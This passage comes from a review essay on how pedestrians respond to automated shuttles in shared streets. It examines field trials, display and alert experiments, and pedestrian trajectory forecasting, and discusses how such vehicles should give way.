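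Further along the route, the observers recorded 264 passing encounters on a straight stretch with no kerb, between a builders' hoarding and an open area by the river. About 17 per cent of the people were jogging or cycling and the rest were walking. Hulse reports that 95 per cent moved over for a pod that met them head-on and 73 per cent for one that came from behind. Some were probably at the side already, so the figures mean little unless compared with the baseline of 200 people who had the lane to themselves.

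| Where people were | No pod | Pod head-on | Pod from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, riverside edge | 33% | 82% | 70% |
| Hoarding side | 13% | 14% | 3% |
| Middle, or spread across the lane | 54% | 5% | 27% |

In the baseline, 54 of every 100 people were in the middle of the lane. That fell to 5 when a pod came head-on and 27 when it came from behind. If the people who met a pod would otherwise have spread out like those in the baseline, about nine in ten of those in the way moved aside for a pod coming head-on, but only half did for one coming from behind. The true shares are probably a little lower, because the baseline had more groups, which tend to spread across the lane.

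People moved to the open side whichever direction they were walking, rather than keeping left, as British road rules would have them do. Hulse takes this as a sign of discomfort. It may be, but few people would choose to stand between a wall and any vehicle, so the preference may have nothing to do with the missing driver.

Most people (68 per cent) kept to the same speed while the pod passed, and 30 per cent slowed down. Nine per cent of people walking alone slowed down, compared with 50 per cent of those in pairs and 63 per cent of those in larger groups. Groups were also less likely to move over. Hulse suggests that companions make an opponent seem less formidable, an effect that psychologists have measured in other settings. A more mundane explanation is that friends walking side by side have to fall in behind one another to let a vehicle past, which means someone has to slow down. Some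 groups were probably talking and hadn't noticed the pod.

### Bold at the junction, cautious in the lane

Hardly anyone at the junction waited for a pod, but a short way along the same lane nearly everyone got out of its path. Some of this contrast comes from how the responses were categorized. "Did not wait" includes 27 people who let the pod go first, which makes people at the junction look bolder than they were, and "moved over" includes people who were never in the way, which makes people in the lane look more cautious than they were.

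The rest could be due to the difference in delay. Waiting for a pod 10 metres away to clear the crossing point takes a little over three seconds, while stepping aside in the lane takes almost no time, so even people who trusted the pod completely had reason to make way in the lane.

Hulse favours unfamiliarity as the explanation for what happened in the lane: people there were not used to motor vehicles, so when one came they fell back on the habit of keeping to the side. That is plausible, but the pods were just as unfamiliar at the junction, where few people held back.

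Hulse concludes that Millard-Ball's prediction was not borne out. Hulse's reasons are that people did not rate pedestrians as safer around automated vehicles, that they adjusted as the pod got close and made way in the lane, and that there were no collisions. I find most of these reasons weak.

The lane encounters do not test his prediction, which is about crossing. The lack of collisions does not test it either, since he expects people to step out precisely because the vehicle will brake. Only the 66 crossings are relevant, but no vehicle with a driver used that junction for comparison, so Hulse has to set them against other researchers' figures from other streets. Hulse also lacked the resources to record systematically how the pods behaved, so nobody knows how often one braked for a pedestrian.

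Most people also cannot have had much experience of the pods, because there were only four, running on a 3.4-kilometre route for a few weeks. Hulse accepts that people may grow bolder as they get to know the vehicles. In Greenwich, though, people did not start exploiting the pods straight away.

### Other shuttles among pedestrians

De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022), in *Interact or counteract?*, filmed two shuttles on a 1.2-kilometre waterfront route in Oslo between May and November 2019. Two of the five cameras covered shared space or something close to it, where the shuttles reached at most 10 km/h at one location and 7 km/h at the other. In about 200 head-on encounters there, more than 90 per cent of pedestrians moved out of the way. When the shuttle came from behind, 85 per cent did (45 of 53 encounters). The Greenwich figure of 73 per cent comes from about the same number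 of encounters, so the difference could be due to chance.

The Oslo shuttles followed a programmed path and could not steer round anyone, so a person who stayed put blocked their way. This may be why so many people moved. Even so, the shuttle slowed or stopped in about 40 per cent of the head-on encounters, because people were slow to react. De Ceunynck and colleagues had the impression that most of those who stayed put had not realised the shuttle could not swerve.

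De Ceunynck and colleagues compared the shuttles with ordinary drivers only on the more conventional part of the route, and compared how they treated pedestrians only at marked crossings. The shuttles failed to give way to pedestrians in 26 per cent of 78 encounters at one site and in half of 32 at another. Drivers failed in 31 per cent of 81 and in half of 82. The shuttles were therefore no more reliable than the drivers, and De Ceunynck and colleagues point out that people cannot learn to exploit a shuttle's always stopping if it sometimes doesn't stop.

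Two earlier trials, in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, were part of the European project CityMobil2. In *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues coded about 23 hours of video from cameras on the shuttles, recorded in La Rochelle in March 2015 and in Trikala in early 2016. The shuttles averaged between 7 and 14 km/h. In La Rochelle they ran mostly through a wide shared space, and in Trikala mostly in their own marked lane. The table includes cyclists and drivers as well as pedestrians.

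| What the other road user did | La Rochelle (245) | Trikala (271) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed alongside the shuttle | 57% | 31% |
| Crossed in front of it | 25% | 46% |
| Changed course | 11% | 13% |
| Stopped to let it go | 6% | 8% |
| "Tested" it | 1% | 1% |

People crossed in front of the shuttle much more often where it had its own lane. Madigan and colleagues think people in the shared space could adjust their route from far away and so avoid crossing close to the shuttle. If so, the counts understate how much people avoided it, because the coders recorded an interaction only when somebody came into the shuttle's path within about five metres or visibly changed what they were doing. A person who drifted aside 30 metres away might do neither.

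The coders also marked 14 near misses in 23 hours, or one every hour and 40 minutes, though Madigan and colleagues give the rate as roughly one every three hours. Few appear to involve people taking advantage of a machine. Five of the nine in Trikala happened at pedestrian crossings, where people on foot had good reason to expect the shuttle to stop. Four of the five in La Rochelle involved people strolling, sitting or standing about in the street, some with their backs to the shuttle.

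For *Investigating User Requirements for Communication Between Automated Vehicles and Vulnerable Road Users* (2019), Löcken, Wintersberger and colleagues filmed a small number of encounters on roads without markings in Germany. Hulse summarises the results. People passing the vehicle left about as much room as they would for an ordinary one, though some stepped onto the grass verge. Some refused to move when it came up behind them. Three inattentive pedestrians crossed less than 10 metres in front of it, and two others hesitated. The study gives no rates, but some pedestrians were bold and others cautious, as at Greenwich.

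Measuring position and speed avoids having to sort behaviour into categories. *Investigating the behaviors of cyclists and pedestrians under automated shuttle operation* (Flötteröd, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) used cameras to track every road user on a campus street in Linköping, Sweden, where shuttles and cyclists share a central path with pedestrian paths on either side. Pedestrians mostly stayed at least three metres to the side of the shuttle's line of travel, and more than four metres once it was within 10 metres of them. They rarely used the central path even without a shuttle, and their share of recorded positions on it fell only from 7.2 to 5.3 per cent when one was present. The share for cyclists fell much more, from 68 to 47 per cent.

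Pedestrians going the same way as the shuttle averaged 1.42 metres a second when one was present and 1.25 when none was. Flötteröd and colleagues suggest that the shuttle gave people a sense of urgency, but also offer a better explanation. Far fewer people crossed the street while a shuttle was there, and if people walking straight ahead go faster than people crossing, the average could rise without anybody speeding up. The data with a shuttle present make up only 2 per cent of the total, from three weekdays, and the cameras missed about 30 per cent of the shuttle's passages. The drop in crossings is what we would expect if people put off crossing until the shuttle had gone.

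### People who provoke the vehicle

Car makers have worried that people will bully vehicles that are obviously driverless. In the CityMobil2 video, five of the 516 interactions involved somebody testing the shuttle. A teenage girl stuck out her leg as it approached, two middle-aged men separately jumped in front of it to see if it would stop, and two teenage boys ran back and forth ahead of it. The fifth case was a man who seemed to be communicating with the operator and may not have been testing the shuttle. Five cases in 23 hours of video is about one every five hours, or two in a ten-hour day of service.

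In Oslo, the coders marked 21 cases of "ignorant or aggressive" behaviour among several thousand interactions with road users of all kinds. Some pedestrians deliberately stepped in front of the shuttle, some cyclists rode straight at it and swerved late, and one e-scooter rider circled it. The shuttle's operating company also told the researchers about a cyclist, not caught on camera, who for some time rode very close to the shuttle almost every day, forcing it to stop.

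In Greenwich, a young man held up a pod and made a hostile gesture. Another man caught up with a pod and nearly pressed his face to its window, which made it stop, then kept staring and gesturing at the people inside, apparently delighted. His intentions were friendlier, but he still delayed the passengers.

These acts were rare in all three places, at around 1 per cent of recorded interactions or less, but the rates are not really comparable. The Oslo coders could mark somebody as ignorant or aggressive for stepping in front of a shuttle that was already very close, whereas Hulse treats about 17 people who did something similar at Greenwich as pedestrians who took a risk. Whether such a step is hostile depends on what the person was thinking, which the observers had to guess.

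Drivers may be less patient than pedestrians, since a slow shuttle holds them up for longer. Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau (2021) report in *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?* that half the drivers at T-junctions in one Norwegian residential area did not give way to the shuttle when they should have. The paper gives no figure for how often the same drivers give way to ordinary cars, so the missing driver may not have affected their behaviour.

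### What regulars learn

Evidence about experienced pedestrians comes mainly from Denmark. *Automated shuttles and 'negotiation in motion'* (Villadsen, Lanng and Hougaard, 2023) covers three trials: four months in a hospital lobby in 2018, seven months on a university campus in 2021, and 21 months on a suburban path in Aalborg, ending in 2021. It draws on 23 days of observation, more than 200 short interviews, and the safety operators' records.

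Some regulars became bolder, much as Millard-Ball predicts. Operators in the hospital said staff moved around "as if the shuttles were not there". An operator in Aalborg said people who knew the area well walked out in front of the shuttle, knowing it would stop, and added, "People wouldn't just jump in front of a city bus". Children there described stepping out to tease the operators. A young man crossed right in front of the shuttle, made it brake, and stopped on the other side to tie his shoelace.

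Other regulars became more considerate. Contractors who often drove onto the campus gave the shuttle more room over time, because they had learned that it took a long time to start again after stopping. Cyclists in Aalborg learned how far ahead of the shuttle they had to be to pull in without triggering its brakes. Villadsen and colleagues conclude that most people kept their distance where there was space, and that forcing the shuttle to give way was the exception.

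The two lessons can both be true if the shuttle's stops affect people differently. A pedestrian who cuts across its path can keep walking, while a van driver behind it has to wait until it moves again. Both have learned that the shuttle stops, but only the pedestrian gains from this. Millard-Ball's prediction would then hold for people used to the shuttle who cross its path, but not for people who have to follow it or share its lane.

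This is a conjecture, because Villadsen and colleagues collected accounts and did not count how often regulars and newcomers stepped out. Operators also have more reason to write down a provocation than an uneventful pass. The nurses may have been walking briskly past obstacles in that lobby long before the shuttle came.

De Ceunynck and colleagues found very little change over the summer in Oslo, which seems to count against learning. But their published tests of change cover only whether the shuttle gave way at crossings and how cyclists overtook it, not whether pedestrians in the shared space moved aside less often in October than in May. In interviews for the same project, some cyclists in Oslo said they had become more inclined to ignore the shuttles' priority, while pedestrians reported no such change.

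Learning can also make people warier. De Ceunynck and colleagues describe later video from one of their sites in which the shuttle and a cyclist sometimes stopped for each other. They suggest the cyclists may have remembered shuttles cutting in front of them the year before.

### Changing only the driver

None of these trials compares a shuttle with the same vehicle driven by a person. The shuttles were new to most people and very slow, and people also make way for slow vehicles with drivers, as they did for the cart in Sydney. The shuttles were also not fully automatic, so pedestrians who seemed calm around them may have been responding to the operators. Pokorny and colleagues report that operators in the Norwegian town of Ski took over the driving when they saw a pedestrian ahead, to avoid a needless stop. Danish operators rang a bell, gestured to people, or held the shuttle at a stop until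 a cyclist had passed.

Experiments with a hidden driver come closer to isolating the effect. Madigan and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Rothenbücher and others in which the driver wore a car-seat costume. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver, but most managed the encounter smoothly as long as the car behaved predictably. In a Swedish study by Lagström and Lundgren (2015), a person sat behind a fake steering wheel while someone on the other side drove. Pedestrians were least willing to cross when the car slowed down but the supposed driver seemed to be reading a newspaper. An inattentive driver may therefore worry people more than an empty seat, although neither study compared the two directly.

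In virtual reality, researchers can change the type of vehicle and nothing else. Hulse describes a Dutch experiment by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues (2019) in which participants decided whether to cross in front of an automated or an ordinary vehicle. At one combination of speed and gap, most people refused to cross in front of the automated vehicle, while more than half crossed in front of the ordinary one. Over the whole experiment, though, gap size, vehicle speed and the type of crossing predicted their choices, but the type of vehicle did not.

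The newest comparison used a real shuttle on a Chemnitz campus. *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (idw, 2026), a university press release, describes several studies that researchers from Chemnitz and Berlin ran there in July and August 2026. In one, the shuttle approached participants at different speeds while appearing to drive itself, to have a driver, or to be under remote control. Participants generally rated the encounters as safe and comfortable, though slightly less so at higher speeds, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the three modes. In another, how the shuttle braked and where it stopped both strongly affected the ratings.

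These initial results describe how an encounter felt to volunteers. A volunteer in a university test can assume that the researchers won't let the shuttle hit anyone, but someone walking to work has to judge the risk alone. Still, the Chemnitz and Dutch results and the better hidden-driver evidence both suggest that how the vehicle moves matters more to pedestrians than who or what is driving it.

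### What a fair test would need

A fair test would have to keep the vehicle's behaviour the same and change only what pedestrians see. The same software could drive the same shuttle through a shared street at the same speed every day. On randomly chosen days, a person in uniform would sit at a disconnected steering wheel. On the other days, the seat would be empty and the safety operator would watch from out of sight. If people crossed closer in front of the shuttle when the seat was empty, the missing driver would be the reason. Adding days with a real driver would show whether people also respond to the way the software drives.

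The observers would have to note where each person was before the shuttle came into view, which would have shown who actually moved over at Greenwich. They would also need to measure the distance at which people stepped out and record far more crossings. To detect a rise from 48 to 60 per cent in the share who cross in front, with the usual margins for error, they would need about 270 crossings in each condition, four times as many as Hulse had.

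The effect of experience is harder to study because few shuttle trials last long enough for pedestrians to get used to the vehicles. Driverless taxis, however, have carried passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco for several years, so many pedestrians there have met them hundreds of times. Researchers could film how closely people step out in front of these taxis and in front of similar cars with drivers on the same streets, and compare residents with visitors. Because the taxis mostly use ordinary roads, the results would apply to people crossing, but they would not show how people walking together in the middle of a quiet street respond to a shuttle coming up behind them.

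## What an automated vehicle should do among pedestrians

Automated vehicles already run among pedestrians, so engineers have to decide how they behave before anyone knows what people who regularly encounter them will learn about them. Engineers have to decide how the vehicle communicates. It could rely on its speed and the distance it keeps, as most drivers do, or it could also have an external display that uses lights, text or sound to indicate what it is doing or has detected. They also have to decide who goes first. The vehicle could stop whenever somebody is in its way, or keep moving and rely on people to step aside.

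In their Sydney campus study, Wang and colleagues recommended that vehicles in shared space keep the distances pedestrians expect, support the warnings pedestrians pass to one another, and alert inattentive people without spoiling the atmosphere of the place. They based these recommendations on watching a cart with a human driver and did not test them.

### The argument over displays

*Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications on external displays. It found agreement that a display should be a simple visual cue that makes the vehicle's intention clear, but lasting disagreement over whether vehicles need one. Companies disagree too. Waymo has tried a dome-shaped display on its cars' roofs in the United States, and Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself. Most automated vehicles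 in China seem to have no such display.

The best argument for a display is that slowing down is ambiguous. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, point out that a vehicle that begins to brake may be giving way, being cautious or unsure what to do. In their virtual reality study, 40 people took part as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. As pedestrians, they had to cross a two-lane road on which an automated vehicle stopped for them. When a band of light on the vehicle pulsed to show that it was yielding, they felt safer, trusted the vehicle more and found the task less demanding, even when bystanders or a passing cyclist distracted them. However, the light always signalled correctly, so relying on it was safe, and most of the measures were of how people felt.

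The experiment in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* is closer to these streets. Its 51 participants crossed a virtual shopping street modelled on Delft, with no lanes, signals or crossings, while a shuttle approached at 15 km/h. The shuttle either kept going or started to brake 12 metres away. In about half the trials, its windscreen showed a pedestrian symbol, green if it was going to stop and red if it was not. The table sorts the 537 valid trials in two ways.

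| | Trials | Crossed before the first shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle kept going | 271 | 30% |
| Shuttle yielded | 266 | 98% |
| No display | 269 | 66% |
| Display | 268 | 62% |

People's behavior depended heavily on whether the shuttle braked and hardly at all on the display. They waited 5.5 seconds on average with or without the display. The researchers suggest that the braking was already clear enough and that people may have stopped noticing the symbol after seeing it several times.

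The published comparison pools the green and red symbols, though, which could hide a small effect. Nearly everyone crossed ahead of a yielding shuttle anyway, so a green symbol could hardly increase crossings. The 13 fewer crossings with the display could nearly all have come from trials with a red symbol, when a display should make people wait. A red symbol might also be hard to use on a real vehicle, because United Nations vehicle rules forbid red lights at the front.

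### What studies of shared space found

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces*, Brill, Payre and colleagues (2023) found 15 studies of displays in places without formal priority. The results were mixed and depended partly on the method. Eight of the studies were online surveys in which people watched videos. In several of these, participants found light signals clear at first sight and said they made them feel safer.

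Field studies were less encouraging. On one university campus, people met a vehicle with a hidden driver and found its light signals unintuitive and only partly trustworthy. They felt less safe than with an ordinary vehicle, though very few believed it was driving itself. On another campus, neither a red and green sign nor a pair of eyes on the windscreen had a significant effect on how people crossed. Some crossed against the stop signal, probably because the vehicle was small and slow.

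Tran and colleagues describe the same split across the wider field, where virtual reality studies tend to give clear, positive results and studies with physical prototypes do not. One reason may be that the display is the most interesting thing in view in a headset or video, while on a real street pedestrians are also attending to friends, phones, shop windows and the vehicle's own movement.

A display can also do harm. In two of the surveys, people reported feeling safer when the lights signalled that the vehicle would yield, even though its movement contradicted them. In other studies, one failure significantly reduced trust. People find instructions such as "walk" easier to understand than descriptions such as "braking", but an instruction can mislead people it was not meant for, which is a particular problem in shared space, where people approach from all sides. Changing the wording may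 not be enough, because in one virtual-reality study "I will stop" made people as careless about other traffic as "After you" did.

In shared space, pedestrians may need to know where the vehicle is heading more than whether it will stop. Brill and colleagues describe an experiment in which people accepted a given gap in front of slow pods more readily in a shared space than on a single-lane road, yet felt less safe there because they were unsure of the pods' path. On an ordinary road, lane markings largely show the path. In another study, people stayed comfortable stepping into the space for longer when the vehicle projected arrows along its planned path than when it used lights resembling turn signals. Showing the path is the strongest reason to use a display, because braking cannot show which side of a person the vehicle will pass.

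### Lights that suit the place

Wang and colleagues' later study, *From Passersby to Placemaking*, examined whether a display could also make a shared space more pleasant. Ten researchers who often used the same Sydney avenue proposed ideas inspired by nature, and the team turned these into three designs. In "glow", the whole body of the vehicle pulsed with blue light. In "wave", the vehicle projected an expanding and shrinking pattern on the ground, like luminous sea water. In "step", the paving tiles lit up as the vehicle rolled over them. Each design also had a pulsing light band at the front of the vehicle, and the baseline was this band alone.

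Twenty-five people watched through a headset as a pod approached at two metres a second and stopped about two metres away. The researchers had told them more than once that the light band meant the pod would stop.

| Design | Mean rank (1 = best) | Perceived safety compared with the light band alone |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 1.84 | No significant difference |
| Wave | 2.32 | No significant difference |
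| Light band alone | 2.80 | – |
| Glow | 3.04 | Significantly lower |

People liked the tiles and the projected waves best, but neither made them feel measurably safer than the plain band did. Nearly a third took the glow to mean the opposite of what was intended, as a demand to move, and some compared it to an ambulance or a police car. They misread it even though the researchers had just explained the lights to them, an explanation that passers-by on a real street would not have had.

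Wang and colleagues also found that people who rated a design as more attractive tended to rate it as safer, and they conclude that attractive displays are likely to make pedestrians feel safer. The correlation is weak support for this conclusion, because some people may simply rate everything highly. The ratings for "step" and "wave" are evidence against the conclusion, since people preferred both designs to the baseline but did not feel significantly safer with them.

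Participants' comments about the tiles are more useful. Many thought the lights showed the vehicle's planned route or the area to keep out of, although the designers had not intended this. Like the projected arrows, the tiles seemed to show people where the vehicle was going. The study has practical limits because the virtual scene was set in early evening, when lights are easy to see, and councils are unlikely to replace their paving with tiles that a shuttle can light up.

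### Keeping the distances people expect

The advice to keep the distance pedestrians expect comes partly from the case of the man in Sydney whom the cart startled from behind. A virtual-reality study of 18 scenarios by Brill and colleagues also supports it. People felt safer when a pod was slower and further away, and distance mattered more than speed.

Passengers also feel less at risk when the vehicle keeps its distance from pedestrians, at least when the pedestrians are crossing. In *Subjective risk and associated electrodermal activity of a self-driving car passenger* (Petit, Charron and Mars, 2023), 27 people in a driving simulator turned a dial to show how much risk of collision they felt as virtual pedestrians crossed a shared street in 32 different ways. Their ratings depended mainly on whether the pedestrian passed before or after the car and on whether the closest distance was 1.5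 or 2.5 metres. The car's speed, 20 or 30 km/h, mattered less.

The right distance is much harder to determine. In the virtual Delft street, people left an average of 1.0 to 1.25 metres between themselves and the shuttle, depending on the angle of approach. On the campus in Linköping, most stayed at least three metres to the side. The room for the Delft experiment was only five metres wide, which may have kept people closer than they would have liked. The distance people keep depends on the space available, so engineers cannot simply copy a figure from one street to another.

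On a narrow street, a vehicle may not have room to pass pedestrians at a comfortable distance. The Sion shuttle was 2.11 metres wide, so a clearance of 1.1 metres on both sides would need a street about 4.3 metres wide, and the Greenwich lane was 3.3 metres wide. In such places a vehicle can keep its distance only by waiting until the person has gone through, or by staying well back behind someone walking ahead.

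### Warnings from one pedestrian to another

Wang and colleagues recommend that vehicles support and acknowledge the warnings that people give one another. In Sydney, a companion gave a warning in 25 of roughly 115 interactions involving groups (22 per cent). The elderly woman at the blocked entrance also warned strangers. These warnings require no action from the vehicle and disturb nobody else.

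But the people who most need a warning often have no companion to give one. About 189 of the 304 interactions involved someone alone, and a person walking alone while looking at a phone depends on a stranger for a warning. Of the inattentive people that Wang and colleagues describe individually, only the schoolboy was warned by someone else in time to stop. A vehicle can make such warnings more likely by being visible early and from all sides, but it cannot rely on them.

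Wang and colleagues suggest that the vehicle could thank people who pass on a warning, and cite an earlier study of a display that said "thank you" to pedestrians. None of this evidence shows that thanking people makes them warn others more often. The software would also have to recognise who had warned whom, and a vehicle that thanks the wrong person or everyone might annoy more people than it pleases.

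### Alerting people who have not noticed

Del Re, Certad and colleagues (2025) tested pedestrian alerts on a university campus in Linz, Austria, in *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments*. A remotely controlled robot drove back and forth along a fixed track. Ten participants walked between signs, crossing the track repeatedly while answering trivia questions on a phone. In half the crossings, they also listened to music through headphones. When participants came close to the track ahead of the robot, they were warned by a sound from the robot, a message in the trivia app, both, or neither.

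The researchers analysed 184 interactions. When they compared interactions with and without a warning, they left out cases in which headphone wearers got only the robot's sound, because participants said they could not hear it reliably. In the rest, people stopped to let the robot pass in 3 of 87 interactions without a warning (3 per cent) and 15 of 82 with one (18 per cent). So a warning made some people wait, but most still went first.

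People who crossed before the robot also left slightly more time after a warning. On average, the robot reached the spot where they had crossed 3.4 seconds after they left it with a warning and 3.0 seconds without one. This difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10), but the increase was significant among headphone wearers (*p* = 0.01).

The test by Del Re and colleagues was too small to support their conclusion that the type of warning made no difference. They made 56 pairwise comparisons and found four significant differences, when chance would produce about three. With ten participants, a few cautious people could account for most of the 15 stops, and the researchers noticed that some people always gave way while others ignored the robot whatever it did.

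The app worked partly because participants were already looking at it. A real pedestrian would need a phone that receives the vehicle's messages, which raises cost and privacy concerns. Relying on such messages can also make people less watchful. Brill and colleagues describe a virtual-reality study in which distracted pedestrians who received text alerts chose longer gaps in traffic than those without alerts, but looked at the road less.

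An alert that everyone on the street can hear is simpler, but it can spoil the place. To limit the noise, the vehicle could alert only people who seem not to have noticed it. Jan and Berns, in *Adaptive Interaction Field Framework for Risk-Aware Navigation of Driverless Minibus*, propose a way to choose them. Their software divides the ground around the minibus into a grid. The minibus has a zone that reaches furthest ahead, and each pedestrian has an ellipse that points in the direction of walking. Each square in the zone has a value for risk, and each square in the ellipse has one for how unaware the person seems, for example because they are on the phone. The software adds up the values wherever the two shapes overlap:

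*S* = Σ (*E* + *V*)

Here *E* is the pedestrian's value in a square, *V* is the minibus's value, and the sum covers every square that both shapes share. When the total is low, the minibus passively signals that it is there. When the total is higher, it communicates directly, for example with a sound, and when the total is highest, it applies emergency braking. Jan and Berns say the minibus drove and interacted better when it used the system, but they give no measurements.

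The Sydney figures show why such a system is attractive. Someone had failed to notice the cart in 37 interactions over 52 drives, less than one per drive, so alerting only those people would hardly disturb anyone. The system's success depends on how well the software recognises them. If the vehicle passes 60 people on a drive, one of whom has not noticed it, and the software wrongly flags one in ten of the others, it will sound about six false alarms for each useful one.

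Jan and Berns treat people walking ahead of the minibus in the same direction as unaware of it. This is cautious, but in Sydney people ahead of the cart changed path in 32 interactions, although the driver hardly used the horn. Many had evidently heard the cart or looked round. A vehicle could therefore stay back for a few seconds to see whether people move before it makes any warning sound.

### Pedestrians who cannot see the vehicle

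Blind people cannot always tell from a vehicle's movement what it will do. A sighted person can see a shuttle brake, but a blind person has to hear it, and an electric shuttle that has stopped may make no sound. They then cannot tell whether it is waiting for them, parked or about to start. Lights and symbols do not help them either.

Research has largely ignored sound signals from vehicles. None of the 15 studies that Brill and colleagues list tested a sound, although one team proposed a display that would combine sound and light. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work in which visually impaired people preferred clear speech to other kinds of message. But listeners must wait for the end of a spoken sentence, visitors may not know the language, and background noise can drown it out. Everyone else in the square also has to hear the message, even if it isn't meant for them.

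Wang and colleagues suggest a quiet artificial motor sound as a less intrusive alternative to the horn. The sound could fall in pitch as the vehicle slows, so that blind people could hear it slowing. People without headphones may have used the Linz robot's noise to judge how close it was. In the later Sydney experiment, every design had the same fading engine sound, so the results cannot show whether the sound helped.

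Even a clear sound does not tell a blind person where to go. Someone who hears a shuttle behind them on a surface without a kerb may not know which side is clear, or may step into its path while trying to avoid it. It is safest for the vehicle to stop or follow at a distance, and to go round only when there is plenty of room. Its software cannot always recognise a blind person, since not all blind people carry a white cane. It should therefore assume that anyone who does not respond to it may be unable to.

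### Forecasting where a pedestrian will go

To keep its distance or decide who needs an alert, the vehicle has to estimate where each person will be in the next few seconds. The simplest forecast assumes that people keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction. More elaborate models learn from recordings of how pedestrians moved.

The researchers in the virtual Delft street built a model called GazeX-LSTM. It takes two seconds of a pedestrian's recent behaviour, sampled 20 times a second, and forecasts the next two seconds:

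1. Three small neural networks process the recent past in order, each keeping a running summary. One covers the person's position and speed, one the distance to the shuttles, and one the direction of gaze. Networks of this type are called long short-term memory networks, hence "LSTM".
2. The model combines the three summaries with four facts about the situation: the angle of approach, whether the shuttle is yielding, whether it has a display, and how many shuttles are coming and how far apart.
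3. For each of the next 40 moments, it gives the most likely position and how far the person might be from it in each direction.

The researchers trained the model on some participants and tested it on others. Their main measure was the final error, the average distance between the forecast position at the end of the two seconds and where the person really was:

Final error = (1/*N*) Σ ‖forecast position − actual position‖

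where *N* is the number of forecasts.

| Information given to the model | Final error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and distance to the shuttles | 23.90 cm | – |
| The above, plus head direction | 23.19 cm | 3.0% |
| The above, plus gaze direction instead of head direction | 22.95 cm | 4.0% |
| Movement, distance and the situation | 22.66 cm | 5.2% |
| Movement, distance, gaze and the situation | 21.88 cm | 8.5% |

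Gaze and the situation together reduced the error by nearly the sum of their separate effects, so they seem to supply different information. The direction of a person's gaze helped, but a simple label for whether they were looking at a shuttle did not. This is a problem for vehicle designs that depend on detecting eye contact.

The improvement is statistically solid, but two centimetres hardly matter to a shuttle that covers more than eight metres in two seconds. The average is also a poor guide to the rare person who suddenly turns back, a kind of case in which the fuller model sometimes did worse than the basic one. A real shuttle would not have the eye tracker built into the participants' headsets. Its cameras could at best estimate head direction, which improved the prediction by 0.7 centimetres. Most of the participants were university students walking alone to a fixed goal.

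### Why models of crossing fit passing encounters badly

Most simulator studies have people cross at right angles to the vehicle's path. The Delft experiment also included angles of 45 and 135 degrees between the two directions of travel. At 45 degrees the shuttle came from behind and to one side, and at 135 degrees it came mostly from in front.

| Angle | Final error, movement and distance only | Final error, with gaze and situation |
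|---|---|---|
| 45° | 27.2 cm | 24.7 cm |
| 90° | 21.3 cm | 19.3 cm |
| 135° | 23.9 cm | 22.3 cm |

The forecasts were least accurate when the shuttle came from behind. At both slanting angles, people bent their paths towards a right-angled crossing, which made their movements harder to predict. Nobody in the experiment walked along the same line as the shuttle, at 0 or 180 degrees, but nearly all the people who changed path in Sydney did.

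A crossing model is likely to do badly there for several reasons. First, it predicts whether someone will cross or wait, but the two friends walking up the middle of the street have to choose which side to move to and when.

A pedestrian's direction from the vehicle also gives less warning of a collision when they are straight ahead than when they are crossing. Petit and colleagues explain that two people or vehicles are on course to collide if the direction in which one sees the other stays constant as they approach. This direction changes as soon as someone crossing speeds up or slows down, but a person straight ahead stays in the same direction whether they are about to step aside or don't know the vehicle is there.

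A two-second forecast is also too short. A shuttle travelling at 7.6 km/h and ten metres behind someone walking at 5 km/h takes about 14 seconds to catch up. The forecast will correctly show her walking straight on, but only until she hears the shuttle. The vehicle needs to determine whether she has noticed it. Gaze helps little while she has her back to the cameras, though a glance over her shoulder would be very informative.

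Companions also matter, because one friend's warning can move a whole group at once. The Delft experiment had only one pedestrian at a time. A better model for passing encounters would forecast when people will notice the vehicle, which side they will choose and whether they will stay together. Training it would require many recordings of people walking ahead of or towards a vehicle, such as those in the Sydney dataset.

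### The cost of always stopping, and of never stopping

The campus cart's worst reported delay from waiting patiently was the two and a half minutes it spent at a blocked entrance. At its usual speed it could have covered more than 300 metres in that time. But it spent about 5.6 hours in the shared spaces, and the only other long wait that Wang and colleagues describe lasted 30 seconds. Together the two waits took up less than 1 per cent of those hours.

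The cart did not stop for everyone, however. In 170 interactions, people mainly reacted by adjusting their movement, and many of them saved the driver a delay. If the cart had stopped for ten seconds each time, it would have lost 28 minutes over the 52 drives, or about half a minute on a typical drive of six and a half minutes. That delay seems acceptable on a quiet campus, but it grows with the number of people, and on a crowded street the vehicle might hardly move, as Millard-Ball predicts.

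Stopping also leaves the problem of how to pass. If the shuttle stops behind the two friends, they walk on and are still in front of it when it starts again. If it stops in front of someone coming towards it in a narrow lane, that person has to squeeze past. Following at walking pace is often better. Over 50 metres, a shuttle that would otherwise travel at 7.6 km/h loses about 12 seconds by following someone who walks at 5 km/h. One that would otherwise travel at 15 km/h loses twice as much, which is one more reason to keep speeds low.

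The people blocking the entrance also did not know the cart was there, because it waited silently. A soft sound after ten seconds would probably have saved more than two minutes and spared a stranger from having to step in. A vehicle can let people know it is waiting without pressing them to move, as long as it stays where it is while it does so.

Soni and Fox's results suggest that a vehicle might get pedestrians to give way by creeping forward, but it would do so by coming closer than they expect and making them uncomfortable. This would most affect people who are slow, frightened or unable to see. It would probably also be illegal in an Australian shared zone.

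Making way takes each pedestrian very little time. Two friends who step aside for a shuttle lose a second or two, while each passenger may lose ten times as much if the shuttle has to follow them. Comparing only these times would favor telling pedestrians to move, but it would leave out interrupted conversations, startled children and people who stop coming, as well as how often pedestrians have to move. The Seoul street with the continuous pattern carried 64 vehicles an hour, so two people who stopped to talk in the middle for ten minutes would have to move about ten times. If the only vehicle were a shuttle every half hour, they would probably not have to move at all.

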